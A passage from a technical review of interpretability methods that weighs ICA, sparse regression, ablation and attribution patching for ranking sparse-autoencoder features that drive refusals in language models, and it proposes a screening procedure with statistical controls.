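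Even a perfect score would reveal little about how the models compute. All three variables come from the same hidden state, whose parts do not influence one another. The arrows describe how stories unfold. Chen and colleagues did not change any of the variables to see what the models would do.

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used ICA to find interpretable directions but did not try to order them causally. They ran it on a million activation vectors from each layer of three models. The ICA directions were more non-Gaussian than the SAE features' write directions, which were more non-Gaussian than random directions. Annotators could label 142 of 150 randomly chosen components.

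Components with higher kurtosis needed less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. In GPT-2 Small, a component for the word "after" had an excess kurtosis of 298 and needed only the word itself. A component that responded to a repeated section heading had an excess kurtosis of 23 and needed about eight tokens.

A ranking by kurtosis would therefore place components that recognize single words near the top. These are loosely upstream because they depend on little earlier computation. But rarity would produce the same pattern, because a feature that fires at constant strength on 0.33% of tokens also has an excess kurtosis of 298.

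*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) comes closer to a causal graph. It fits linear equations for how hidden concepts in a model's activations influence each other, both within a time step and from earlier steps. The influences within a step must contain no loops.

### Sparse regression with a known order

CircuitLasso, the regression method of Yin and colleagues, takes the direction of every connection from the order of the layers. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, it chooses the matrix A that minimizes

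‖Zⱼ − AᵀZᵢ‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

Zᵢ and Zⱼ hold the features of the two layers on all the prompts. The first term measures how badly the earlier features predict the later ones. The second term, λ times the sum of the absolute values in A, pushes most entries of A to exactly zero, and each nonzero entry is a connection. A similar regression links the features of one layer to an outcome.

Yin and colleagues checked the connections on the 17 tasks mentioned earlier, from the InterpBench benchmark. They compared CircuitLasso with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, and with EAP-ig, a version that averages gradients over several points between two inputs. Errors and times in the table are averages over 16 synthetic tasks and one real task. The last two columns cover only the synthetic tasks.

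| Method | Wrong or missing connections | Seconds per task | True connections found | Reported connections that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 | 40% | 71% |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 | 30% | 51% |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 | 49% | 85% |

CircuitLasso was three times as fast as EAP-ig and almost as accurate. But the circuits in the synthetic cases are tiny, averaging 3.3 connections, so a method that reported no connections would make only 3.3 errors per case, compared with 2.3 for CircuitLasso and 2.2 for EAP-ig. CircuitLasso found none of the true connections in four of the 16 cases, and EAP-ig found none in one case.

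The real task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Judging from the averages, CircuitLasso and EAP-ig each had about 16 errors on this task, and plain EAP had about 12. Yin and colleagues do not report how many prompts they used for the benchmark, so it provides no evidence about how well the regression works with few prompts.

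### From 8,551 sentences to a graph of features

They then applied CircuitLasso to SAE features of GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 features in each of 12 layers. The data were 8,551 sentences that linguists had marked as grammatical or ungrammatical, and each feature's value was its average over a sentence's tokens. Each layer therefore had about four times as many features as there were sentences, and each matrix A had more than a billion entries.

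Some of the results are easy to interpret. A layer 12 feature for words ending in "-self" had a chain of similar features leading back to layer 8, and other features combined the meanings of several earlier ones. But the "-self" feature also had a connection from a layer 11 feature for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this connection spurious and suspect that it arose because the two subjects often occur in the same sentences. The data include, for example, "He said that himself was hungry". Knowing the order of the layers did not prevent this error, which is a case of a hidden common cause.

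The regression from final-layer features to the grammar labels overfit badly even with 8,551 sentences. With the best penalty, it classified 95.7% of the training sentences correctly but only 72.8% of new ones. With a penalty so strong that the coefficients almost vanished, it still classified 69.1% of new sentences correctly, so the features added less than four percentage points. Such methods would probably overfit more with 100 prompts.

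The target was also the linguists' judgment rather than GPT-2's output. A high coefficient means that a feature helps a classifier recognize grammatical sentences, not that it affects GPT-2's own behaviour. Yin and colleagues did remove features from GPT-2 and measure the effect on the classifier. On this test, their circuits performed about as well as those from SHIFT, which selects features by their estimated causal effects.

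CircuitLasso's results are encouraging for finding connections in recorded activations, since a linear model found some real ones without any interventions. They are not evidence that non-Gaussianity helps find them, because the regression uses only means and covariances and would give the same answer for Gaussian data with the same covariances. The results are also a baseline for LiNGAM methods, which would have to find connections better than a regression that already has the correct order.

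### An ablation that never touches the network

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) report evidence that looks much stronger. They trained a small SAE with 256 features on layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using 300 examples from each of three sets of reasoning questions. For each set, they kept the 64 most frequently active features and fitted linear equations with a penalty on loops. The resulting graphs had 226 to 260 arrows.

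The "causal fidelity score" used to evaluate the graphs compares the effect of removing well-connected features with the effect of removing random ones. A score of 1 means no difference. The graphs scored 5.65 on average, and random selection scored 1.03.

The removal takes place inside the fitted equations, though. Let cₙᵢ be the value of feature i on example n, and let Wᵢⱼ be the fitted strength of the arrow from i to j. The equations predict feature j as the sum of cₙᵢWᵢⱼ over all features i. Setting feature i to zero therefore lowers the prediction by exactly cₙᵢWᵢⱼ. Meherab and colleagues add up these changes over the examples and average them over the features that i points to, counting only arrows stronger than 0.01. Since all the values involved are positive or zero, their formula simplifies to

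Δᵢ = (sum of cₙᵢ over all examples) × (average strength of the arrows from i).

Calculating this does not require running GPT-2. If the fitted graph had nothing to do with the model's computation, Δᵢ would be the same.

The way Meherab and colleagues choose the features raises the score further. They compare well-connected features, which have the most outgoing arrows, with random ones, many of which have no outgoing arrows and so a Δ close to zero. Dividing by such a small Δ gives a huge ratio, which they cap at 10. If four in ten random features had no outgoing arrows, those pairs alone could contribute 4 points to the average. They consider the score a lower bound because of the cap, but the capped pairs also provide its highest values.

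The comparison with other methods has a similar problem. One baseline is named after ROME, a technique that corrupts a model's input and restores internal states to locate stored facts, but Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that their version only ranks features by the variance of their activations. It scored 3.38, and ranking features by the size of their activations scored 2.48. Both had an advantage over random selection regardless of the graph's structure, because Δᵢ is proportional to the feature's total activation.

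All 64 features also come from one layer, so a correct causal graph would have no arrows between them. The fitted arrows can only reflect shared inputs and competition within the SAE, which allows just 13 features to be active at a time.

### How often a relevant feature is necessary

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, altered the network itself. The task was again for GPT-2 Small to complete sentences with the right name. The SAE had 1,024 features and was trained on layer 9 activations at the last token of 2,000 such prompts. For each of 16 names, Munigety found a feature that was strongly active when that name was the correct answer and weakly active when it belonged to the other person in the sentence.

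Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 on the prompts where that feature should matter. The preference was about 3.8 before the removal, measured as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. With 15 of the features removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

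Munigety takes this as a sign that the model has redundant routes to the answer. The joint removal is weaker evidence than it seems, because each feature responds mainly to one name. On a prompt about Mary, most of the 15 features are nearly inactive, so removing them changes little. A better test of redundancy would remove several features that all respond to Mary.

Among ten of the features, the more selective ones tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With so few features, a correlation that strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it only weakly suggests that selectivity is a poor guide to causal importance. Rewording the prompts gave a clearer result. The features remained strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A ranking of drivers may therefore hold only for one style of prompt.

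Cho and colleagues ran a far larger test with features that respond to a single word. They removed each feature from the residual stream and recorded the change in the logit for its word. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, the logit fell significantly more than when they removed other features of similar strength. These are averages, and most individual features had little effect:

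| Type of word | Features tested | Share that changed the logit by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and digits | 176 | 58% |
| Function words | 1,225 | 38% |
| Proper nouns | 2,222 | 13% |
| Content nouns | 13,827 | 13% |
| Abbreviations | 958 | 9% |

The share is about 15% across these five types combined. Single-word features have unusually high kurtosis, so ranking by kurtosis would put many of them near the top, and most of those would fail this test.

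The effect of removing a feature also depends on where it is in the network. In Gemma 2 2B, removing late features changed the output 13 to 30 times as much as removing early ones. Across two Gemma models, removing early features caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption in the layers that followed as removing late ones. Someone who measures only the output could therefore overlook an upstream feature whose removal changes much of the later computation.

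The results also depend on the choice of SAE. The word's rank among the model's predictions, read at the same layer, stayed within twice its original value after 96 to 98% of removals with the LlamaScope SAEs, compared with 62 to 71% with GemmaScope SAEs on Gemma 2. Two investigators studying the same behaviour with different SAEs might therefore disagree about which features are necessary.

### Removing features in groups

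If several features carry the same information, removing them together should have a larger effect than removing one alone. The best evidence for this comes from Deng and colleagues, who used a handful of prompts to extract groups of correlated features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B. They kept only the five most active features at each token and layer, and discarded those that fire on more than 1% of tokens in general text. For most prompts, only a few of the resulting groups had a large effect on the output.

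They then removed one group and amplified another. In questions about countries, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group made the model answer about Nigeria. Replacing one country with another succeeded 96% of the time, changing the question (for example, from the capital to the language) 93%, and changing both 90%. The method was less reliable for verbs, where replacing the verb worked 48% of the time and replacing the instruction 23%.

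These results are somewhat encouraging for an investigator with 16,384 features and 100 prompts, because Deng and colleagues used correlations from very few prompts to find groups of features that control the output, and they did not need non-Gaussianity. Their success also suggests testing near copies of a feature as a group, since if only one copy is removed, the others may still produce the same effect.

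### Upstream features on a single prompt

An investigator can also trace upstream features without statistics across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues build a linear version of a model for a single prompt and use it to produce an attribution graph, which shows the features active on that prompt and how much each contributes directly to later features and to the output. The investigator starts at the output and follows the largest contributions backwards. This requires only one prompt, so it works even when features outnumber prompts.

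Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a similar linear approximation to trace individual MLP neurons instead of learned features. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, which requires identifying the state first. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for separate steps, including the step from city to state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. This reproduced an earlier result based on transcoders.

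A perfect exogeneity test would miss the neurons for the state, because they depend on earlier neurons that respond to the city. Tracing backwards from the output finds both sets of neurons.

Deng and colleagues note that attribution graphs can contain hundreds of densely connected nodes, which people then have to group by hand. Each graph also applies to only one prompt, so finding the usual causes of refusal would mean comparing graphs from many prompts.

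Averaging the contributions over prompts is a simple alternative. Arora and colleagues did this on a task where the model had to choose a singular or plural verb, using 300 pairs of prompts to find neurons and 40 more for testing. About 200 neurons accounted for almost all of the behaviour. The model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb when they replaced all the other neurons' values with averages, and lost nearly all of it when they replaced only the 200.

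### What each method costs

Suppose an investigator has 200 prompts and wants to rank 16,384 features by their effect on refusal. Removing each feature in turn on every prompt takes about 3.3 million forward passes (16,384 × 200). If the investigator tests only features active at the last token, and about 100 are active there on each prompt, about 20,000 passes are enough. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt.

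| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every feature | 3,276,800 | 0 |
| Remove only active features at the last token | 20,000 | 0 |
| Attribution patching | 400 | 200 |
| Record activations | 200 | 0 |

The first two rows leave out the 200 ordinary runs that provide the comparison.

Yin and colleagues estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Attribution patching therefore takes as much computation as 800 forward passes, four times what is needed to record the activations. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For a model with 8 billion parameters, prompts of 50 tokens and hardware that achieves 100 trillion operations a second, recording takes about two seconds and attribution patching about six. Removing every feature would take about seven hours. These figures are idealized,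 but saving computation is no reason to replace attribution patching with a non-Gaussianity test in this case.

The saving is larger for connections between features. Attribution patching estimates how every feature in one layer affects a single later feature by running a backward pass from that later feature on each prompt. With 16,384 later features and 200 prompts, that again comes to about 3.3 million passes, or 20,000 if only the 100 features active at the last token are targets. Regression can estimate all the connections from activations recorded in the same 200 forward passes, although fitting a matrix with 268 million entries also takes time.

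Regression was moderately faster even when the outcome was a single label. Yin and colleagues looked for features that let a classifier use gender to guess people's professions from their biographies. CircuitLasso, which uses regression, took 37 seconds on a model with 70 million parameters and 107 seconds on one with 9 billion, while SHIFT took 258 and 908 seconds.

### If gradients are so cheap

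The main objection to using non-Gaussianity is that an investigator with access to the model can already rank upstream features by gradient in a few hundred passes. Unlike J, the gradient ranking also depends on the behaviour being studied. If a feature plays no part in refusal, its gradient with respect to refusal will be close to zero, however high its J.

An investigator may have recorded activations but no access to the weights, and so be unable to compute gradients or intervene. A non-Gaussianity test could still rank the features, but the investigator couldn't check the ranking on the model. The test would also need to improve on simpler methods that work on the same data, such as comparing each feature's average activation on refused and answered prompts. Unlike J, that comparison uses information about which prompts were refused.

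Gradients can also mislead. On InterpBench, the two gradient methods missed more than half of the true connections on average, though CircuitLasso, which uses recorded activations, did no better, missing 60%. Arora and colleagues describe integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several steps between two inputs, as noisy in deep models. They solved this problem with another gradient method, which treats the nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers on each prompt. It needs one backward pass instead of ten and was more accurate in almost every comparison.

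Attribution patching and the removal of single features can both miss redundant causes. Suppose features A₁ and A₂ both feed B, and B = min(1, A₁ + A₂). When A₁ and A₂ are both 1, a small change in either leaves B at 1, so the gradients that attribution patching uses are zero. Removing either feature completely also leaves B at 1. B falls to 0 only when both are removed.

J does not depend on a feature's effect on B, so this redundancy would not lower the scores of A₁ and A₂. Having no effect on B would not lower a feature's score either. At most, an investigator could use high J scores to pick A₁ and A₂ as candidates for joint removal, but would still need some other reason to pair them.

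## Ranking candidate drivers and checking them

An exogeneity score does not depend on the behaviour, so it cannot distinguish the poison feature in the invented refusal example from the capital-letters feature, which has no effect on refusals. The investigator also needs to measure how much each feature contributes to the behaviour. Medical researchers have developed such measures to find root causes, the earliest changes in the chain of events that leads to a disease. One approach estimates each variable's disturbance and then measures how much that disturbance contributes to the diagnosis.

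### Disturbances as root causes

Strobl and Lasko (2022), in *Identifying Patient-Specific Root Causes of Disease*, define root causes separately for each patient, as variables whose disturbances raise that patient's probability of the diagnosis. Their algorithm, Root Causal Inference (RCI), works as follows:

1. Remove variables that appear to be independent of the diagnosis.
2. Use a faster version of DirectLiNGAM to estimate the disturbances of the remaining variables.
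3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the diagnosis from the disturbances.
4. For each patient, multiply each disturbance eᵢ by its regression coefficient δᵢ.

The product Sᵢ = eᵢδᵢ is a Shapley value, which is one contributor's share of a total. Here the total is the amount by which the disturbances raise or lower the log-odds of the diagnosis. A follow-up, *Sample-Specific Root Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2022), interprets the coefficient as the total causal effect of the disturbance on the diagnosis, along every path.

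For example, a chain of three features might have x₁ = e₁, x₂ = 0.8x₁ + e₂ and x₃ = 0.5x₂ + e₃, with the log-odds of refusal equal to 2x₃ plus a constant. On one prompt, e₁ = 3, e₂ = 0 and e₃ = 0.1, so x₃ = 1.3 and the log-odds are 2.6 above the constant. A regression on the features themselves would attribute all 2.6 to x₃, the only direct cause. The total effects of e₁, e₂ and e₃ on the log-odds are 0.8, 1 and 2 per unit, so RCI attributes 2.4 to x₁, nothing to x₂ and 0.2 to x₃. It would also attribute nothing to a feature with no path to refusal.

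Strobl and Lasko tested RCI on 900 simulated data sets that met its assumptions. They scored how well each method ranked every patient's root causes, with 1 as a perfect score. The table shows the results for 100 variables. One competing method looks for direct causes and effects of the diagnosis, and the other ranks variables by a t-test between patients and healthy people.

| Samples | RCI | Direct causes and effects | t-tests |
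|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.472 | 0.498 | 0.490 |
| 1,000 | 0.798 | 0.682 | 0.581 |
| 10,000 | 0.945 | 0.707 | 0.589 |

With 100 samples, RCI was no better than a t-test, even though the data suited it perfectly. With the same number of samples but only ten variables, it scored 0.755, compared with 0.588 for the t-tests. Estimated disturbances are therefore unlikely to help much with 100 prompts unless there are very few variables. RCI also did best on two medical data sets, with 258 and 2,031 people, but both had far more people than variables.

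### One patient and 19,736 genes

*Root cause discovery via permutations and Cholesky decomposition* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2024) uses a table much closer in shape to the investigator's. It covers 19,736 genes and 423 people with suspected genetic disorders, or about 47 times as many genes as people. For 58 of these people, doctors had already identified the mutated gene that probably caused the disease. The task was to find that gene by comparing the patient's gene activity with everyone else's.

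Li and colleagues try different orders of the variables. In each order, they predict every variable from those before it and divide the patient's prediction error by the usual size of such errors. If the order places the mutated gene after its direct causes and before its effects, only that gene should have an unusual error. They prove that if exactly one variable has a non-zero expected error, it must be the root cause, even if the rest of the order is wrong.

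For example, let x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = 2x₁ + e₂, where both disturbances have variance 1. Suppose a mutation raises x₁ by 10 and therefore x₂ by 20. The expected errors are 10 and 0 with x₁ first, and 8.9 and 4.5 with x₂ first. Only the correct order leaves a single unusual variable, so x₁ is the root cause. The calculation uses only means and covariances, so it works even when the noise is Gaussian.

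For the gene data, Li and colleagues used a version without a theoretical guarantee. For each gene whose value is somewhat unusual, it uses lasso regression to select a small set of genes that predict it, then tries different orders of the genes in that set. It ranked the known gene first for 28 of the 58 patients and in the top 20 for 51. Compared with ranking genes by how unusual the patient's values were, it ranked the known gene higher for 30 patients and lower for 10. For one patient, the known gene moved from rank 3,057 to first. Li and colleagues also tried DirectLiNGAM, but it had not finished processing any patient after seven days.

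These results show that a root-cause search can succeed with far more variables than samples. However, the method assumes that a single variable has shifted by a large amount, which is reasonable for a mutation but not for a change of prompt, because two prompts usually differ in many early features at once. The method also assumes no loops. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (2025) drops that assumption, which would suit features averaged over a generated reply, but its method returns a shortlist instead of a single root cause.

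### Taking the order from experiments

Another option is to find the causal order by experiment before estimating any contributions. Strobl and Gamazon, in *Discovering root causal genes with high-throughput perturbations*, use laboratory data in which researchers suppressed genes one at a time and recorded which others responded. Their algorithm uses these responses to identify possible causes of each gene. In separate tissue samples, it then calculates

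Φᵢ = |E(Y | causes of xᵢ, and xᵢ) − E(Y | causes of xᵢ)|,

where Y measures the patient's symptoms. This is how much the prediction of Y changes when the gene's own value becomes known in addition to its causes. It captures the contribution of the gene's disturbance without estimating the disturbance itself.

In simulations with 2,500 genes and 200 tissue samples, this algorithm was the most accurate of the six that Strobl and Gamazon compared. LiNGAM had difficulty outperforming ordinary multivariate regression, which they attribute to measurement error. Knowing the order was therefore more useful than non-Gaussianity, but learning it required simulated experiments on about 500,000 cells. In a language model, the layers provide part of the order without such experiments.

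### A procedure for screening features

The procedure below is a proposal that combines methods from the studies described so far, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole. It assumes 200 prompts, half for ranking the features and half for checking the ranking.

| Step | Input | Output | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the behaviour measure and the prompts | A behaviour, such as refusal | One number per prompt, and two sets of 100 prompts | The number barely varies, or depends mainly on wording |
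| Drop rare features | Features recorded on the ranking prompts | Features that fire on 5 to 95 of the 100 prompts | Slightly different limits give a different top 50 |
| Impose the layer order | Remaining features, sorted by layer | An estimated disturbance for each feature | Earlier layers predict nothing on prompts left out of the fit |
| Score the features | Features, disturbances and the behaviour measure | An exogeneity score, a contribution and a top 50 | The ranking mostly follows firing rate |
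| Resample the prompts | The ranking prompts, redrawn at least 100 times | Candidates that stay in the top 50 | The lists have few features in common |
| Patch the candidates | Persistent candidates and the checking prompts | The measured effect of each candidate | Candidates include no more drivers than the controls do |

A continuous behaviour measure is better than a yes-or-no label because it shows how close the model came to refusing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses the probability of one set of tokens minus the probability of a competing set. For refusals, the two sets could be words that typically begin a refusal and words that typically begin an answer.

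A prompt's wording can also affect which circuits are found, circuits being the parts of a network responsible for a task. Wu and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small using single prompts about subject-verb agreement. The prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. An investigator should therefore start with one template and repeat the study with another, since a ranking pooled across templates could mix two mechanisms.

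The limits on firing rate exclude features that are almost always off or almost always on, because J scores these highest. Under the earlier Zipf calculation, about 300 of a layer's 16,384 features would remain. Near copies in different layers should stay grouped so that the investigator can later remove them all at once.

To estimate the disturbances, the investigator can use lasso regression to predict each feature from those in earlier layers, and keep the residuals. Features in the same layer should never be used to predict one another. The residuals must come from prompts left out of the fit. With 100 prompts, for example, the investigator can fit on 80, predict the other 20, and repeat until every prompt has been left out once. If the residuals came from the prompts used in the fit, a regression with hundreds of predictors could fit chance patterns and make them far too small.

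The exogeneity score is J, compared only among features with similar firing rates. A simpler alternative is the share of a feature's variance that earlier layers predict, where a low share suggests exogeneity. Using both would show whether non-Gaussianity adds any information beyond the layer order.

The contribution is also easy to calculate. If the behaviour measure y is a weighted sum of independent disturbances with weights θᵢ, plus independent noise, then the share of its variance that comes from feature i is

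θᵢ² var(eᵢ) / var(y),

which equals the squared correlation between eᵢ and y. There is no need to fit 300 coefficients to 100 prompts. But an exogenous feature equals its own disturbance, so its contribution is just its squared correlation with the behaviour. Estimating disturbances can improve on plain correlation only by changing the scores of features that have causes in the table, such as x₃ in the chain. The estimates are also noisy. Among 300 unrelated features, the largest correlation on 100 prompts would be about 0.3 by chance.

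The top 50 could then be the features with the largest contributions among those in the upper half for exogeneity. The investigator should choose this rule before patching anything, because trying several rules and reporting the best would exaggerate the result.

Resampling the prompts shows how much the list depends on the particular prompts used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated gradient-based circuit searches on 100 bootstrap samples. On average, two circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either one. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. By the same measure, two lists of 50 features would have about 36 in common at 56% and about 45 at 80%.

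The limits on firing rate should be applied only once, to the original prompts, because a feature that fires on exactly five of them would fall below the limit in 44% of bootstrap samples. Stability across those samples is not evidence that a ranking is correct, since a ranking by firing rate alone could also be very stable. The same limitation applied when Shimizu and colleagues resampled their gene expression data.

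Before patching the candidates in the last step, the investigator should also decide how much the behaviour measure must change for a feature to count as a driver. As Joshi and colleagues explain, a positive result shows that this intervention changes refusals under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that the feature is *the* refusal mechanism or that it would matter on new kinds of jailbreak. A negative result can also mislead, because redundant pathways may compensate for the missing feature.

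### What the ranking has to beat

The investigator should patch the top 50 features from several other rankings on the same prompts:

- Random features with the same firing rates as the candidates show whether the ranking adds anything to firing rate.
- A ranking by firing rate alone, in either direction, shows how far the simplest possible score would get.
- Plain correlation with the behaviour shows whether the exogeneity scores and disturbances were worth estimating.
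- Attribution patching shows what an investigator with access to gradients could achieve at little cost.
- A ranking with shuffled behaviour values shows how many drivers the procedure finds when it has no information about refusals.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's method is a more careful alternative to the correlation control when the behaviour has only two outcomes. They use a rank-sum test to compare each feature's values between groups of prompts, control the false discovery rate and discard small differences. Wu and colleagues offer a version of attribution patching called CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the activation actually moves at that step. In their tests, the circuits CEAP found from different samples of prompts agreed with each other at least as well as those found by the standard integrated-gradient method.

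Shuffling would not change a ranking by J alone, so only the contribution can make the list specific to refusals. If the study uses several templates, the investigator should shuffle within each one so that differences between templates are not mistaken for information about refusals.

A network with random weights is another useful control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of a dead salmon's brain scans found apparent responses to photographs of people. The paper gives an example with a randomly initialized copy of the language model BERT and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive at p < 0.05, before correction for the number of tests. If the screening procedure returned an equally convincing list of refusal features from a random network,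 the list from the trained network would be weak evidence.

Under the Zipf calculation, about 40 of the 100 features active on a prompt would pass the firing limits, so setting each of these to zero in turn on 100 prompts would take about 4,000 runs for one layer. That is few enough to measure every remaining feature's effect and score all the rankings against the same results. A layer this small therefore hardly needs screening, but the exercise would show whether the ranking can be trusted when patching takes much more work, for example when each run produces a long reply that someone has to grade.

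### Why chance is too low a bar

Suppose 0.5% of the 16,384 features, or 82, are drivers. Fifty random picks would contain 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 drivers on average. The probability of three or more is

1 − 0.995⁵⁰ − 50(0.005)(0.995⁴⁹) − 1,225(0.005²)(0.995⁴⁸) ≈ 0.002,

or about 0.2%. A top 50 with three drivers would therefore look like strong evidence for the ranking.

But most of the 16,384 features could not be drivers, because about 77% would not fire on any of the 100 prompts. Suppose all 82 drivers are among the roughly 1,200 features that fire on more than one prompt. Fifty random picks from those 1,200 would contain 3.4 drivers on average, and three or more about two thirds of the time, so the ranking would have done no more than exclude inactive features.

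The firing limits further increase the number of hits expected by chance. If all 82 drivers are among the 300 features that pass, 50 random picks from the 300 would contain about 14 drivers. Three hits would then be far below chance, and the ranking would need about 20 to be clearly better than chance.

Firing rate can also predict which of the remaining features turn out to be drivers. If removing a feature changes the refusal measure by 0.2 whenever it fires, its average effect over 100 prompts is 0.1 if it fires on 50 of them and 0.01 if it fires on five. A ranking that favours common features would therefore find more drivers even if it contained no causal information. To show that it captures more than firing rate, the ranking has to find more drivers than a random selection of features with matching firing rates.

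### Testing the procedure on known answers

Before relying on the procedure, an investigator could try it on networks whose circuits are known, such as the 16 synthetic InterpBench cases that Yin and colleagues used. The investigator would rank the components without using the known circuit, then count how many of the top ones belong to it. Since each circuit has only about three connections, the investigator would need to pool results across cases. Missed components deserve as much attention as false ones, because missed connections accounted for most of the errors of all the methods Yin and colleagues tested. However, these networks are small, and the test would rank their own components instead of SAE features.

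An investigator could test the procedure in the language model itself by adding a disturbance to a feature already known to affect refusals, chosen from the earliest recorded layer. For each prompt, they draw a random number independently from a non-Gaussian distribution, add that multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and let the later layers recompute. This gives the feature an independent disturbance, which features in the network normally lack. Its contribution should then rise above those of the later features that respond to it. Repeating the test with a feature that has no effect on refusals should give a contribution near zero.

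The investigator can then reduce the added noise until the procedure no longer finds the planted feature. This would show how strong an independent disturbance must be for the procedure to detect it with 100 prompts. If the procedure fails even when the noise is large, there is little reason to trust its ranking of the unmodified features.
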